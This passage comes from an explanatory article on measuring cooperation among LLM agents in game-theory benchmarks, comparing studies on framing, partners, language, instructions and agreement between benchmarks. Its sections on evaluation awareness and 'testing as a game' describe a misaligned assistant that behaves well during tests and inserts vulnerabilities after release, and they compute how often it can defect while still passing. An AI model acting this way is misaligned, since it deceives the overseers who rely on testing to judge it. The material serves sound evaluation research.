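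An agent's score also depends on who wrote the contract. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as keeping the money, whatever the others did. In the trust game, most models managed this only 50% to 67% of the time. The group needs only one good proposal, so an agent that writes poor contracts can still score well if its partner writes good ones.

A tester interested in motives could look at what the contract leaves open. For example, it might apply to only five of ten rounds, with the agents knowing which five. An agent that cooperates in those rounds and defects in the others is probably responding to the payments. The proposals are also informative, since an agent that could share the gains equally may write itself a large fee instead. (Two sellers could use the same mechanism to fix prices, so the tester should check who pays for the agreement.)

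### Partners that resemble the agent

In self-play, an agent may have a selfish reason to cooperate even in a single round with no contract. If its partner is likely to make the same choice, cooperating will probably lead to mutual cooperation, whereas defecting rules it out.

Suppose both players plan to cooperate, and one considers defecting instead. Let *b* be the probability that the other would make the same switch. The player then expects

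*b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 5 = 5 − 4*b*

which is less than the 3 points from cooperating if *b* is above 1/2. Philosophers disagree about this reasoning, because the player's choice doesn't cause the other's. Evidential decision theory counts the correlation as a reason to cooperate, and causal decision theory doesn't.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested how models respond to such a correlation. They told nine models how similar they were to their partner, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, and asked for a move in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected.

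Six of the nine models, including Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, defected at 0% similarity and cooperated fully by the time it reached 60% to 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when similarity was 80%, but it stopped cooperating as similarity rose further. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. The models' reasoning again focused on their own payoffs and hardly mentioned the group's welfare.

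Most of the models didn't examine where the similarity score came from. In another experiment, the researchers told the models that the score came from one of ten tests, which ranged from moral dilemmas to random coin tosses. Only DeepSeek and Gemma 4 largely dismissed the random tests, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when a random test gave a similarity of 100%. Another player could exploit this by inventing a high score.

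The models also overestimated how similar they were to each other, which made them more cooperative. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, their answers differed so much that they achieved only 2% of the possible gain from cooperation when similarity was scored by agreement. They achieved 62% when they read each other's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity themselves.

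An agent may cooperate at a high rate in self-play because it believes its partner is a copy of itself. A tester can check this by running the same game twice, keeping the partner's behaviour the same but telling the agent in one version that its partner is a copy and in the other that it is a different model. If the agent cooperates less in the second version, its cooperation depended at least partly on that belief.

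### Teamwork with strangers

The Alignment League Benchmark estimates how much an agent adds to randomly drawn teams. If teams that include agent A average 52 points and teams without it average 44, then A adds about 8 points. Without random draws, A's teams might score higher because A had better teammates. The estimate applies only to this pool of agents, because an agent's contribution depends on its teammates. A good gatherer adds a lot to a team that lacks one, but much less to a team that already has three.

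Agents in *Cogs vs Clips* can barely communicate. According to Softmax, a good player must work out what its teammates intend, make its own intentions easy to read, and adapt as conditions change. An agent needs these skills with strangers, and few of the games described so far test them separately from bargaining.

Because teammates share one score, an agent never has to split a gain or keep a promise it would gain by breaking, so the game can't show whether it would do either. Two agents might each add 8 points to their teams' scores, even though one of them would hoard supplies if they counted only toward its own score.

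A designer could let each agent store energy that adds to a private score, then compare the agent's contribution to the team before and after this change. The comparison would show how much of the agent's teamwork depended on having nothing to gain by holding back.

### Choosing the partners

A mixed-motive test needs several kinds of partner, because each reveals something different. The table assumes a repeated game with a known last round.

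| Partner | An agent that pursues win-win outcomes | A selfish agent that plans well |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates, even after a defection | Cooperates | Defects |
| Reciprocates | Cooperates | Cooperates until near the end |
| Always defects | Defects, perhaps after an offer of peace | Defects, perhaps after an offer of peace |
| Copy of itself | Cooperates | Depends on what it expects a copy to do |

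A partner that always cooperates best distinguishes the two agents, as long as both know it won't retaliate. The test also needs exploiters to identify agents that let others take advantage of them. Exploiters should be a minority, because almost any sensible agent looks uncooperative in a group of defectors.

This is also why testers should report results by type of partner. Suppose an agent cooperates fully with nine reciprocators and exploits the one partner who never retaliates. Its average cooperation rate is 90%, but this high average hides the one result showing that the agent cooperates out of self-interest.

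Some partners should stay secret until the final test, as in the Concordia contest, so that developers can't tune their agents to them. Partners should also differ in how they behave, which different model names don't guarantee. When Kundu and colleagues compared five models on four benchmarks, the similarity scores ranged from 62% to 99%, excluding the agreement scores on Humanity's Last Exam. In *CoopEval*, two of the six agents were versions of the same Gemini model, which gave that model extra weight in every agent's average. The benchmark therefore also reports deviation ratings, a ranking method whose order doesn't change when copies of a model are added to the pool.

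Human players would be the most useful addition to tests of a model that will work with people. Neither the Concordia contest nor *CoopEval* included them, and Softmax has only announced plans to add them. Human players are slow and expensive, and their behaviour varies between sessions. A practical compromise is to use programs and models as the other players in most games, then have people play in a smaller number and check whether the agents keep the same ranking.

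## Other causes of a cooperative score

Even with well-chosen partners, an agent may cooperate for reasons other than wanting a good outcome for everyone. It may be responding to the story used to present the payoffs, repeating a textbook answer, following an instruction, overlooking a more profitable move, or behaving well because it recognises that it is being tested. A tester can check for most of these by changing one feature of the game and rerunning it.

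### The story around the payoffs

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, presented the same payoffs in different stories. They tested three older models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2, on the Prisoner's Dilemma, the stag hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Delight, in which cooperating is each player's best choice whatever the other does. Each game had five settings, including a summit between heads of state, a business meeting and a chat between friends. The researchers ran every combination of game and setting 300 times per model.

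In most settings, GPT-4 mainly cooperated in the stag hunt and the Prisoner's Delight and defected in the other two games. Between friends, it cooperated in all four. GPT-3.5's choices depended more on the setting than on the game.

Friends may reasonably care about more than points, so a story about friends could have changed the game itself. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain a choice in the friends' Prisoner's Dilemma, it named the friendship as its ultimate goal and said it expected the other player to cooperate. It wasn't trying to get the highest combined total, which comes when one player defects and gets 10 points while the other cooperates and gets 2. Mutual cooperation gives them 5 each.

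*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that wording had large effects in newer models. The researchers started with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of about 1,600 risks from AI. GPT-5.1 identified 604 that involved strategic choices by several parties, matched each with the simple two-player games that fitted it and wrote a story for every match. It then rejected the stories that were unrealistic or didn't fit their game, which left 1,535. The first version, from February 2026, had 2,009. Two people classified 30 of the stories by game and agreed with each other on 26.

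In one Prisoner's Dilemma, a defence minister must choose between verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and faster deployment, while a rival country faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended limits and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended acceleration. Each model chose for both sides, so it was in effect playing itself. The stories described the outcomes without numbers.

The table shows how often a selection of the 15 models made the choices that produced the highest total payoff.

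| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt | All six games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 92% | 70% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 87% | 84% | 81% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77% | 71% | 79% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 79% | 31% | 46% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% | 35% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 77% | 57% | 61% |

The researchers then added the numerical payoffs to the stories. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, models reached the highest total 10.6 percentage points less often and played a Nash equilibrium 7.7 points more often. The effect varied widely between models. The GPT-5 models and three others fell by 15 to 30 points, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and two more hardly changed, and Grok 4.1 Fast changed in the opposite direction.

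When the researchers removed the stories and left only the payoffs, models chose the Nash equilibrium in 91% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas. This means they cooperated at most about 9% of the time, compared with about half the time when the games had stories.

The stories contain information that the payoffs leave out, so a model that cooperates only in the stories isn't necessarily selfish underneath and merely prompted to be polite. The arms race story mentions a frightened public and the danger of accidental escalation. A model that accepts limits there but defects when shown only the payoff table may be considering people outside the game. A tester could check this by writing a second story with the same payoffs and no outsiders, such as two shops choosing how much to spend on advertising. If an agent cooperates only in the first story, concern for outsiders or the story's moral tone explains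 its choice better than concern for the other player.

Cobben and colleagues also had a model classify 12,255 written explanations from four of the models. Explanations about maximising one's own payoff were 27 percentage points more common when the outcome was worse for the group, and explanations about the total payoff were 21 points more common when the outcome was best for the group. This fits the idea that making the numbers explicit changes what models focus on, though a model's explanation may not describe what produced its choice.

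The order of the options can create what looks like cooperation. In the benchmark's coordination games, two players succeed if they pick the same option without talking. Two copies of a model that tend to pick the first option will match without reasoning about each other. Models succeeded 85% of the time when the prompt included the payoffs, but shuffling the options reduced their success by 10.5 percentage points on average. GPT-5.2 and two other advanced models lost only 3 to 6 points.

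Testers should therefore use several stories, shuffle the options separately for each player, and report the results for each story, just as they should for each type of partner.

### The language of play

Researchers usually test agents in English, although many agents will work in other languages. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) reports a public goods game run in English and Vietnamese with Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. In each of ten rounds, three agents chose whether to put 10 points into a pot, which the game multiplied by 1.1, 2 or 2.9 and divided equally among them. Even at 2.9, a contributor got back only 9.67 of its own 10 points.

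The agents generally cooperated more in English. When the prompt gave them a cooperative personality, the gap between the languages reached 29 percentage points. Language made the most difference to GPT-4o's results and almost none to Mistral Large's. Each condition had at most ten runs, and all three models are much less capable than today's.

Huynh and colleagues also used a trained classifier to identify models' strategies in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in five languages, but their results are less clear about which languages favour cooperation. In the main text, they report that Arabic and Vietnamese prompts led to more defection, but in the appendix they report the most unconditional defection in English and the most unconditional cooperation in Vietnamese.

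The researchers suggest that the models absorbed cultural norms along with each language, but a model may also just understand the rules better in one language than in another. In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with very small penalties, Claude 3.5 Haiku defected unusually often in Vietnamese. The researchers suspect that it misread the numbers and tried to make its penalties larger. (The payoff table they print for this version also has two entries the wrong way round, so the model may have been playing a different game.)

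A tester can separate these explanations by quizzing the agent on the rules in each language and comparing its play only in languages where it passes. A second translator can also translate the prompt back into the original language, which can reveal that the first translation replaced a neutral word with a moral one.

### Famous games

A large part of the internet's text will include many discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and any model trained on it may repeat their conclusions without examining the payoffs. Lorè and Heydari found that GPT-4 tended to describe every game as a Prisoner's Dilemma. It described a stag hunt this way, but still cooperated because it predicted that the other player would see the mutual benefit.

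Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) offer some indirect evidence in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*. They compared how well 120 pairs of models predicted people's choices. Each pair consisted of a model before and after alignment training, which teaches it to give responses that people approve of. In single-round games, the aligned models predicted better in about four of five comparisons, and their predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium. In games with many rounds, the models without this training predicted better, by almost ten comparisons to one.

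The study measured prediction, so it doesn't show that models play from memory. Its single-round games had newly generated payoffs, but Shapira and colleagues point out that training data is full of games with the same structure. Changing the payoffs in a test game may therefore not be enough to make it unfamiliar.

A better check keeps the game's familiar appearance but changes the right answer. This version of the Prisoner's Dilemma swaps the usual payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

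| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both players now score more from mutual "defection" than from mutual "cooperation", and each scores more by defecting whatever the other does. A selfish agent, a joint maximiser and an agent that pursues win-win outcomes should all defect. An agent that still cooperates is probably responding to the word "cooperate" or to its memory of the original game, unless it cares only about its partner's points.

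The tester should also do the reverse, keeping the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma but disguising the game, as the investment game did with its green and blue projects. If an agent cooperates in the recognisable game but not in the disguised one, its cooperation depended on recognising the game or on the names of the moves. *CoopEval* left out the names of its games, but a capable model could still identify a Prisoner's Dilemma from its payoffs.

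### Doing what the prompt asks

Many of the prompts described earlier told agents to maximise their own points. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so the game mostly tests whether the agent follows instructions.

| Goal in the prompt | If the agent cooperates | If the agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own points | It made a mistake, or its concern for the other player outweighed the instruction | It may be selfish or just obedient |
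| Maximise the total | It may be cooperative or just obedient | It made a mistake or ignored the instruction |
| None, only the rules | It may be cooperative, though other explanations remain | It may be selfish, or have assumed that points were the goal |

An instruction to win is harsher still, because it has the same effect as a rule that only one player can win.

These effects can be strong. In the experiment in English and Vietnamese, all three models contributed only 0% to 2% of the time in both languages when the prompt gave agents a selfish personality. The prompt template also told every agent, including those with a cooperative personality, to maximise its personal payoff. The cooperative agents therefore had conflicting instructions, so their contributions partly reflect which one they gave more weight.

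Cobben and colleagues tried to make six models more cooperative by adding text to the prompt. The text described messages between the players, a contract, penalties for breaking an agreement, side payments or a trusted mediator, each in four styles of writing. Without these additions, the models reached the highest total payoff 62% of the time. Contracts raised this by 3 percentage points and the mediator by 31. The mediator privately recommended a move to each player, so part of this improvement may come only from the models' tendency to follow advice.

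Some additions had the opposite effect. In Chicken, crashes in which neither player gave way rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts. Models that had been assured the other side would give way often went straight ahead, exploiting a promise meant to help them cooperate. A tester who looked only at the average across games would have missed this.

A model's score may depend on its role as well as its goal. The models in this benchmark advised a decision-maker rather than playing for themselves, so a recommendation to defect could reflect loyalty to the decision-maker. The same model might behave differently as a player.

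Leaving out the goal gives the agent more freedom, but most deployed agents work for someone. A tester can instead keep a realistic instruction and look at choices the instruction leaves open. Suppose an agent is told to earn as many points as possible, and two deals each give it 7. The first gives its partner 7 and the second gives its partner 2. A positional agent would pick the second, while an indifferent agent might pick either. If the indifferent agent chose at random, it would pick the first deal ten times in a row about once in a thousand attempts. An agent that always picks the first deal shows some regard for its partner, although only when this doesn't lower its own score.

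### Missing the selfish move

An agent may cooperate because it doesn't notice an opportunity to exploit the other player. In the friends' Prisoner's Dilemma, LLaMa-2 wrote that it would get 10 points by defecting against a cooperator. It then cooperated on the grounds that this offered "the highest possible score", which was 5. The tester would have recorded a cooperative move that came from an error in arithmetic.

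Errors can make an agent look hostile too. In the Prisoner's Delight, GPT-3.5 defected after claiming that 2 points were more than 3. Lorè and Heydari note that its frequent defection in this game could indicate spite, meaning pleasure in the other player's losses, but the faulty arithmetic is a simpler explanation.

Today's models rarely make such simple mistakes with a small table. In GT-HARMBENCH, models played the equilibrium 91% of the time in the bare Prisoner's Dilemmas. This suggests that most of the models could find the selfish move, so inability doesn't explain most of their cooperation in the stories. But results varied widely between models, and the average doesn't show that every model could find that move. Llama 3.2 3B cooperated more than Gemini 3 Pro, but it is a very small model, so its higher score alone is not good evidence of more goodwill.

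A tester should ask for proof that the agent can find and carry out the selfish strategy. The agent plays the same game with the same partners, but with an instruction to earn as much as possible for itself. Its skill at selfish play is then

(points under that instruction − points from always cooperating) / (most points available − points from always cooperating)

In ten rounds of the usual Prisoner's Dilemma against a partner that always cooperates, constant cooperation earns 30 points and constant defection earns 50. An agent that earns 46 when asked to be selfish gets 16 of the 20 extra points available, for a score of 0.8. If it earns 30 without that instruction, it gave up at least 16 points it could have earned. If it earns 30 both times, the tester can learn very little about its motives from its cooperation.

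A low score could also mean that the agent refused to exploit its partner. To distinguish refusal from inability, the tester can ask the agent which plan would earn a selfish player the most. The tester should ask in a separate conversation, since the question could prompt selfish play. In a simple game, an agent that describes the right plan but doesn't follow it is probably refusing. In a longer game such as the fishery, describing a plan is much easier than carrying it out, so a good description doesn't show that the agent could have exploited its partner.

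An agent may also pass the check but not think of defecting unless someone mentions it. This could be one reason why the conventional models in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' study contributed more than the reasoning models. An agent that considers exploiting its partner in a written plan and decides against it gives better evidence of a cooperative disposition than one that never mentions the possibility.

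### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model may cooperate more when it thinks somebody is grading it, or it may instead exploit a partner more freely if it believes the partner and the losses are imaginary.

Researchers measure a model's ability to tell tests from real use by showing it transcripts of both and asking which are tests. The usual score is the probability that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. Needham and colleagues tested nine leading models this way in 2025, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores in that study reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

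Li and colleagues built a newer benchmark with 746 transcripts and tested 12 models on it. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored highest among that company's models.

Small differences between models mean less than they appear to. Every model rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, and the writer's identity accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings. A set of questions that brought out one model's ability could also understate another's by as much as 0.08, so the researchers chose up to five for each model from a list of 20.

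These scores measure whether a model can recognize a test when asked. They don't show whether it would raise the possibility unprompted or act on its answer. Cobben and colleagues looked for signs of unprompted test awareness in their own benchmark by having a model read the reasoning of ten of the tested models. It found such signs in only 0.34% of samples on average, and in no more than 2% for any model.

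That is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that don't reason at length mentioned being tested less than 1% of the time, though their behaviour did not clearly suggest they were unaware. They also cite several studies in which changing models' internal signals of test awareness changed their safety-relevant behaviour. Nobody has shown how much this awareness affects play in cooperation games.

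A tester can measure how recognisable a game is as a test by asking the agent whether transcripts of it look like one. The tester can then run versions that have the same payoffs but look more or less like tests. If cooperation falls as the game becomes harder to recognise, the high score in the obvious version was partly a response to being tested. A points table and a numbered list of rounds probably make most games easy to recognise, but an agent negotiating a delivery schedule could face the same payoffs in a much more natural setting.

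### Testing as a game of its own

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) treats the test itself as a game in which the AI chooses how to behave and the tester decides whether to release it. The AI doesn't have to be conscious or have real desires for this to apply. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, behaved as if they had a strategy because engineers had programmed them to reduce their emissions during official tests.

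Their main example is a coding assistant. A company gives it 1,000 tests and plans to use it 10,000 times afterward. Each time, the assistant either complies by writing secure code or defects by inserting a vulnerability. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it would prefer to defect once released. The company releases the assistant only if it finds no vulnerability in any test, and an aligned assistant always passes.

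Let *b* be the chance that a misaligned assistant passes. Since the two kinds are equally likely beforehand, the chance that an assistant is misaligned after a perfect record is

*b* / (1 + *b*)

Everything depends on *b*, and therefore on what the company assumes about the assistant.

| Assumption about a misaligned assistant | Chance that it passes | Chance of misalignment after a pass |
|---|---|---|
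| Defects at random 1% of the time | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Can't tell tests from real use, and plans accordingly | 37% | 27% |
| Always knows which is which | 100% | 50% |

Under the first assumption, a perfect record is excellent evidence that the assistant is aligned, because 1,000 tests would almost certainly have exposed a misaligned one. Under the last, a misaligned assistant cares only about what happens after release and would comply in every test, so a perfect record leaves the company as uncertain as it was before testing.

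The middle case is more complicated. The assistant has to pick a single probability of defecting, *p*, that applies to tests and real use alike. If it gains 1 point from each defection after release and nothing from complying, it wants to maximise

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × *p* × 10,000

The first part is its chance of passing, and the rest is what it expects to gain afterwards. The assistant's best choice is *p* = 1/1,001. It then passes 37% of the time and, if it passes, inserts about ten vulnerabilities in 10,000 uses. In this model, running 10,000 tests instead would barely change its chance of passing, because the assistant would defect less often to compensate, but the expected number of vulnerabilities would fall to about one.

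The difference between conduct and motive is even clearer if the assistant also gains a little from complying after release. If complying is worth at least 1/1,001 of a point per use, constant compliance is its best strategy, according to the formula of Kovařík and colleagues. The assistant then passes every test and also behaves well in use, because it can't distinguish the two. The company still can't tell whether the assistant is misaligned, but under these assumptions it gets secure code anyway.

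Real tests fall between the extremes, since an AI may occasionally see something that could only occur in a test or only in real use. The researchers show that extra tests may then help or be useless, depending on whether the AI is more likely to see such a sign in a test or in real use. They warn against treating any of these simple models as a description of reality.

### When good behaviour is informative

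The same calculation works for a cooperation game if *b* is the chance that an agent without a cooperative disposition would still cooperate. Suppose half of all agents have the disposition and always cooperate. If 90% of the others would also cooperate, a cooperative result lowers the chance that an agent lacks the disposition only from 50% to 47%. If just 10% of them would, it lowers that chance to 9%. A misleading story, an instruction to share, a missed opportunity and an agent's belief that good play will get it released each raise *b*.

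Cooperation can still be informative when the AI recognises the test. The pessimistic result assumes that the AI cares only about what happens after release. If an agent also wants points in the game itself, perhaps because its training rewarded high scores, then it gives up something it wants by sharing them, even when it knows about the test. The tester can make that sacrifice larger by increasing what the agent could gain from exploiting its partner, and see whether it continues to share.

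An agent that finds a difficult deal benefiting four players has shown that it can find such deals, whatever it believes about the test. Failing to find one doesn't show that an agent lacks the skill, because it may not have tried.

Finally, the tester has to be able to notice bad behaviour. Kovařík and colleagues consider an AI with a third option, which looks the same as compliance but serves the AI's own aims somewhat less well than open defection. A misaligned AI with this option would never truly comply, and a perfect record would not show whether it had used the option. In a cooperation game, an agent might keep every promise about its catch but write contracts that give it most of the gains, and a tester who records only broken promises would give it full marks.

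## Whether different games rank the same agents alike

After ruling out other explanations for a score in one game, a tester can compare it with scores in other games. If the games all measure the same cooperative disposition, agents that score high in one should score high in the others. The scores also shouldn't simply follow general ability, because then the games would only measure that ability.

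Both checks rely on correlations. A correlation of 1 between two games means that agents' scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that an agent's score in one game doesn't help predict its score in the other. In an invented example, two games test cooperation and two test planning. In each pair, one game uses a table of points and the other takes place in a fishery.

| Invented correlations | Cooperation, fishery | Planning, points table | Planning, fishery |
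|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation, points table** | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| **Cooperation, fishery** | | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| **Planning, points table** | | | 0.75 |

The 0.70 and the 0.75 should be high, because each compares two measures of the same quality. The other four entries should be low. Of these, the 0.25 and 0.30 are a little higher than the other two because each pair shares a type of game, and an agent that handles fishery prompts well does better in both fishery games.

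If the correlation were 0.90 instead of 0.30, the fishery's cooperation score would mostly reflect planning. Something like this happened in GovSim, where models' skill at choosing a sustainable amount correlated at about 0.96 with how long their groups survived.

### A battery of 38 games

Affonso's April 2026 study collected the kind of data needed for such a table. Its 38 games cover cooperation, coordination, fairness, trust, competition, negotiation, risk and strategic depth (how many steps ahead a player reasons). The 25 models came from seven developers and made 826,990 decisions. Sixteen of the models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other, copies of themselves and programmed strategies, with five trials of each combination. The other nine, all frontier models, played only the programmed strategies.

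The models scored fairly alike in some kinds of game, with coordination rates from 0.62 to 0.85, strategic depth from 0.54 to 0.90 and a competitiveness index from 0.28 to 0.38. They differed far more in cooperation, which ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and in trust, which ranged from 0.03 to 0.66 on a 0-to-1 scale. Affonso concludes that models converge on competitive reasoning and diverge on cooperation.

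Part of that contrast arises because coordination rates have less room to fall than cooperation rates, since two agents that choose at random between two options still match half the time. GPT-5 Nano and Opus 4.6, the models with the 48-fold gap, also faced different opponents. Among the nine frontier models, the gap is smaller but still large, at about threefold, from 23.0% for GPT-5.3 to 71.5%.

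| Developer | Models | Cooperation rate | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 39.3–71.5% | 0.57 |
| Google | 6 | 8.3–56.8% | 0.44 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 1.5–53.7% | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 31.0–36.6% | 0.41 |
| Alibaba | 1 | 49.4% | 0.45 |
| Mistral | 1 | 37.5% | 0.50 |
| Meta | 1 | 19.9% | 0.59 |

Affonso calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation, but cooperation rates differ by up to 52 percentage points among OpenAI's models alone, compared with 70 points across all models. Anthropic's models look more consistent. Its four frontier models all cooperated about 70% of the time, and its two cheaper Haiku entries about 40%.

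Opponents may explain some of that gap too. Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds, and Haiku 4.5's in only 50%. If Haiku had met as much cooperation as Opus did and responded to it as before, its rate after the first round would have been about 51% instead of 37%. (This may overstate the effect, since some of Haiku's partners were probably reacting to its own defections.)

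Cooperation also fell across generations of OpenAI's Mini models, from 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) to 38.5% (GPT-4.1 Mini) and then 6.3% (GPT-5 Mini). It rose across generations of Google's Flash models, from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) to 28.5% (2.5) and then 56.8% (3). By Affonso's figures, a company that replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would see defection rise from about 50% to 94%. That is less than double, so the figures don't support his warning that the new model would defect 33 times more often.

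### Do the 38 games agree?

The paper reports no correlations between individual games. Its closest comparison is between cooperation and trust. GPT-5 Nano was lowest on both, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest trust score and the third-highest cooperation rate. But Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had a high trust score and one of the lowest cooperation rates. Across the seven developers' averages, the correlation between cooperation and trust is about 0.1. Without Meta it is about 0.8, so the result depends heavily on one model. The dataset is public, so another researcher could calculate the correlations for all 25 models and every pair of games.

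The evidence from bargaining games is mixed. Affonso finds that the more cooperative models didn't demand a smaller share of the pot, and suggests that cooperation and tough bargaining are separate qualities. But he also reports that Anthropic's models, which include the four most cooperative, demanded 32% to 41% of the pot, while OpenAI's newest models demanded more.

He also used principal component analysis, which reduces many measurements to a few underlying dimensions. The first two dimensions accounted for about 35% of the variation, and he interprets them as prosociality and strategic competence. But the measurements described how the models played, such as how random or consistent their choices were, so the dimension he calls prosociality could be something quite different from concern for others.

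The cooperation score pools ten games, four of which are versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The frontier models faced 13 programmed strategies in that game and only a few in most others, so it probably dominates their scores. In the "harsh" version, a lone defector gets 7 and mutual cooperation gives 3 each. Two players who took turns defecting would average 3.5 each, the best result for both, but would score only 50% for cooperation. In the "medium" version, a lone defector gets 6, so taking turns earns exactly as much as steady cooperation.

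Affonso acknowledges that he ran only one trial per combination for each frontier model. He planned versions with other stories, goals and personalities but didn't run them at scale. He also says it is unknown whether the results carry over to negotiation in ordinary language.

### The same models in different studies

Comparing separate studies gives a rough idea of how consistently different games rank the same agents. Three models appear both in this battery and in the Prisoner's Dilemma stories of Cobben and colleagues.

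| Model | Cobben and colleagues, single decisions in stories | Affonso, repeated games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 56.2% |

Claude ranks first in both, but Llama and Gemini swap places. Gemini's results are consistent if it cooperates mainly when a partner can retaliate, which is possible only in repeated games. Llama's results are harder to explain. It contributed more than any other model in the public goods game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, yet it ranked fifth from the bottom in the battery. In the battery, it also cooperated more often after a partner defected (22.2%) than after a partner cooperated (14.3%), which neither selfishness nor goodwill explains well.

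*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a similar disagreement in older models. They were surprisingly cooperative in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did poorly in Bach or Stravinsky, where both players want to pick the same concert but prefer different ones. The overview notes that models can understand an opponent without acting on that understanding. An agent that is willing to cooperate could therefore score low in such a game because it coordinates poorly.

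### Common factors and general ability

Researchers have studied agreement between ordinary benchmarks in more detail. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, starts from factor models, which psychologists use to infer hidden qualities from test scores. In the simplest case,

score = loading × hidden ability + error

A test's loading is how strongly it depends on the ability. Mathematics tests should all have high loadings on one factor, and history tests should have low loadings on it.

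In practice, one factor tends to dominate. In an earlier study that Kearns discusses, one factor accounted for 66% of the variation in the scores of 591 models. He argues that such factors may largely reflect model size, because larger models do better at most things. His own method lets the hidden abilities behind the scores depend on size. He fitted it to the results of 4,395 models on 19 sets of problems, which ranged from logic to detecting sarcasm but did not measure cooperation. It fitted better than an ordinary factor model, and the dominant factor disappeared.

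A tester comparing games can make a simpler correction for general ability. Let *r* be the correlation between two cooperation games, and let *a* and *b* be their correlations with a test of ability. The correlation that remains after allowing for ability is

(*r* − *a* × *b*) / √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

If two games correlate at 0.49 and each correlates with ability at 0.7, ability explains all the agreement between them, because 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and the correlation after controlling for ability is zero. Without that control, 0.49 would look like decent evidence of a shared disposition. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found less cooperation in reasoning models, so cooperation doesn't always rise with ability. But if cooperation fell with ability in both games, the agreement between them could be just as misleading, because the product of two negative correlations is positive.

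In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. They dropped eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings, then tested whether rankings were more similar between benchmarks on the same topic than between benchmarks on different topics.

For capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning, rankings agreed well, but often just as well across topics as within them, so these benchmarks may not measure separate abilities. For safety topics such as bias and refusing harmful requests, benchmarks on the same topic often agreed weakly or not at all. When scored by accuracy, BBQ, a well-known bias test, ranked models more like reasoning tests do. Its questions describe ambiguous situations, and a model can get them wrong through prejudice or poor reasoning, much as a group of agents can empty a lake through greed or poor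 planning.

Benchmarks that shared a scoring format, such as multiple choice, also tended to agree, and format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as topic did. Format could affect games in the same way. Ten games that all offer two lettered options over ten rounds may agree because they share a template, so a tester should include a very different game, such as a negotiation in ordinary language.

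None of the 56 benchmarks in Desai and colleagues' study measured cooperation. They also left out multi-turn tasks, which excludes repeated games, and didn't correct for general ability. The study therefore can't show whether cooperation games share a factor, but its method would be well suited to testing this.

### Repeating the test

Two games can't agree with each other if neither agrees with itself. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result, from 0 (pure noise) to 1. It limits the correlation a tester can expect to see:

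observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of game A × reliability of game B)

If two games each have a reliability of 0.5, their scores would correlate at only 0.5 even if both measured exactly the same trait. A true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.4.

Averaging more runs makes scores more reliable. If a single run has a reliability of 0.4, the average of five similar runs has a reliability of about 0.77. The battery's frontier models had one trial per combination, so their scores in individual games are probably much noisier than their overall averages. The spread between models, such as the narrow range in coordination, doesn't measure reliability, but when models barely differ, even a little noise can reorder them.

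Testing few models also leaves the correlation between games uncertain. With 25 unrelated models, an observed correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0 to 0.7. The uncertainty is greater when some models come from the same family, because they resemble each other. Desai and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole families when they calculated their margins of error.

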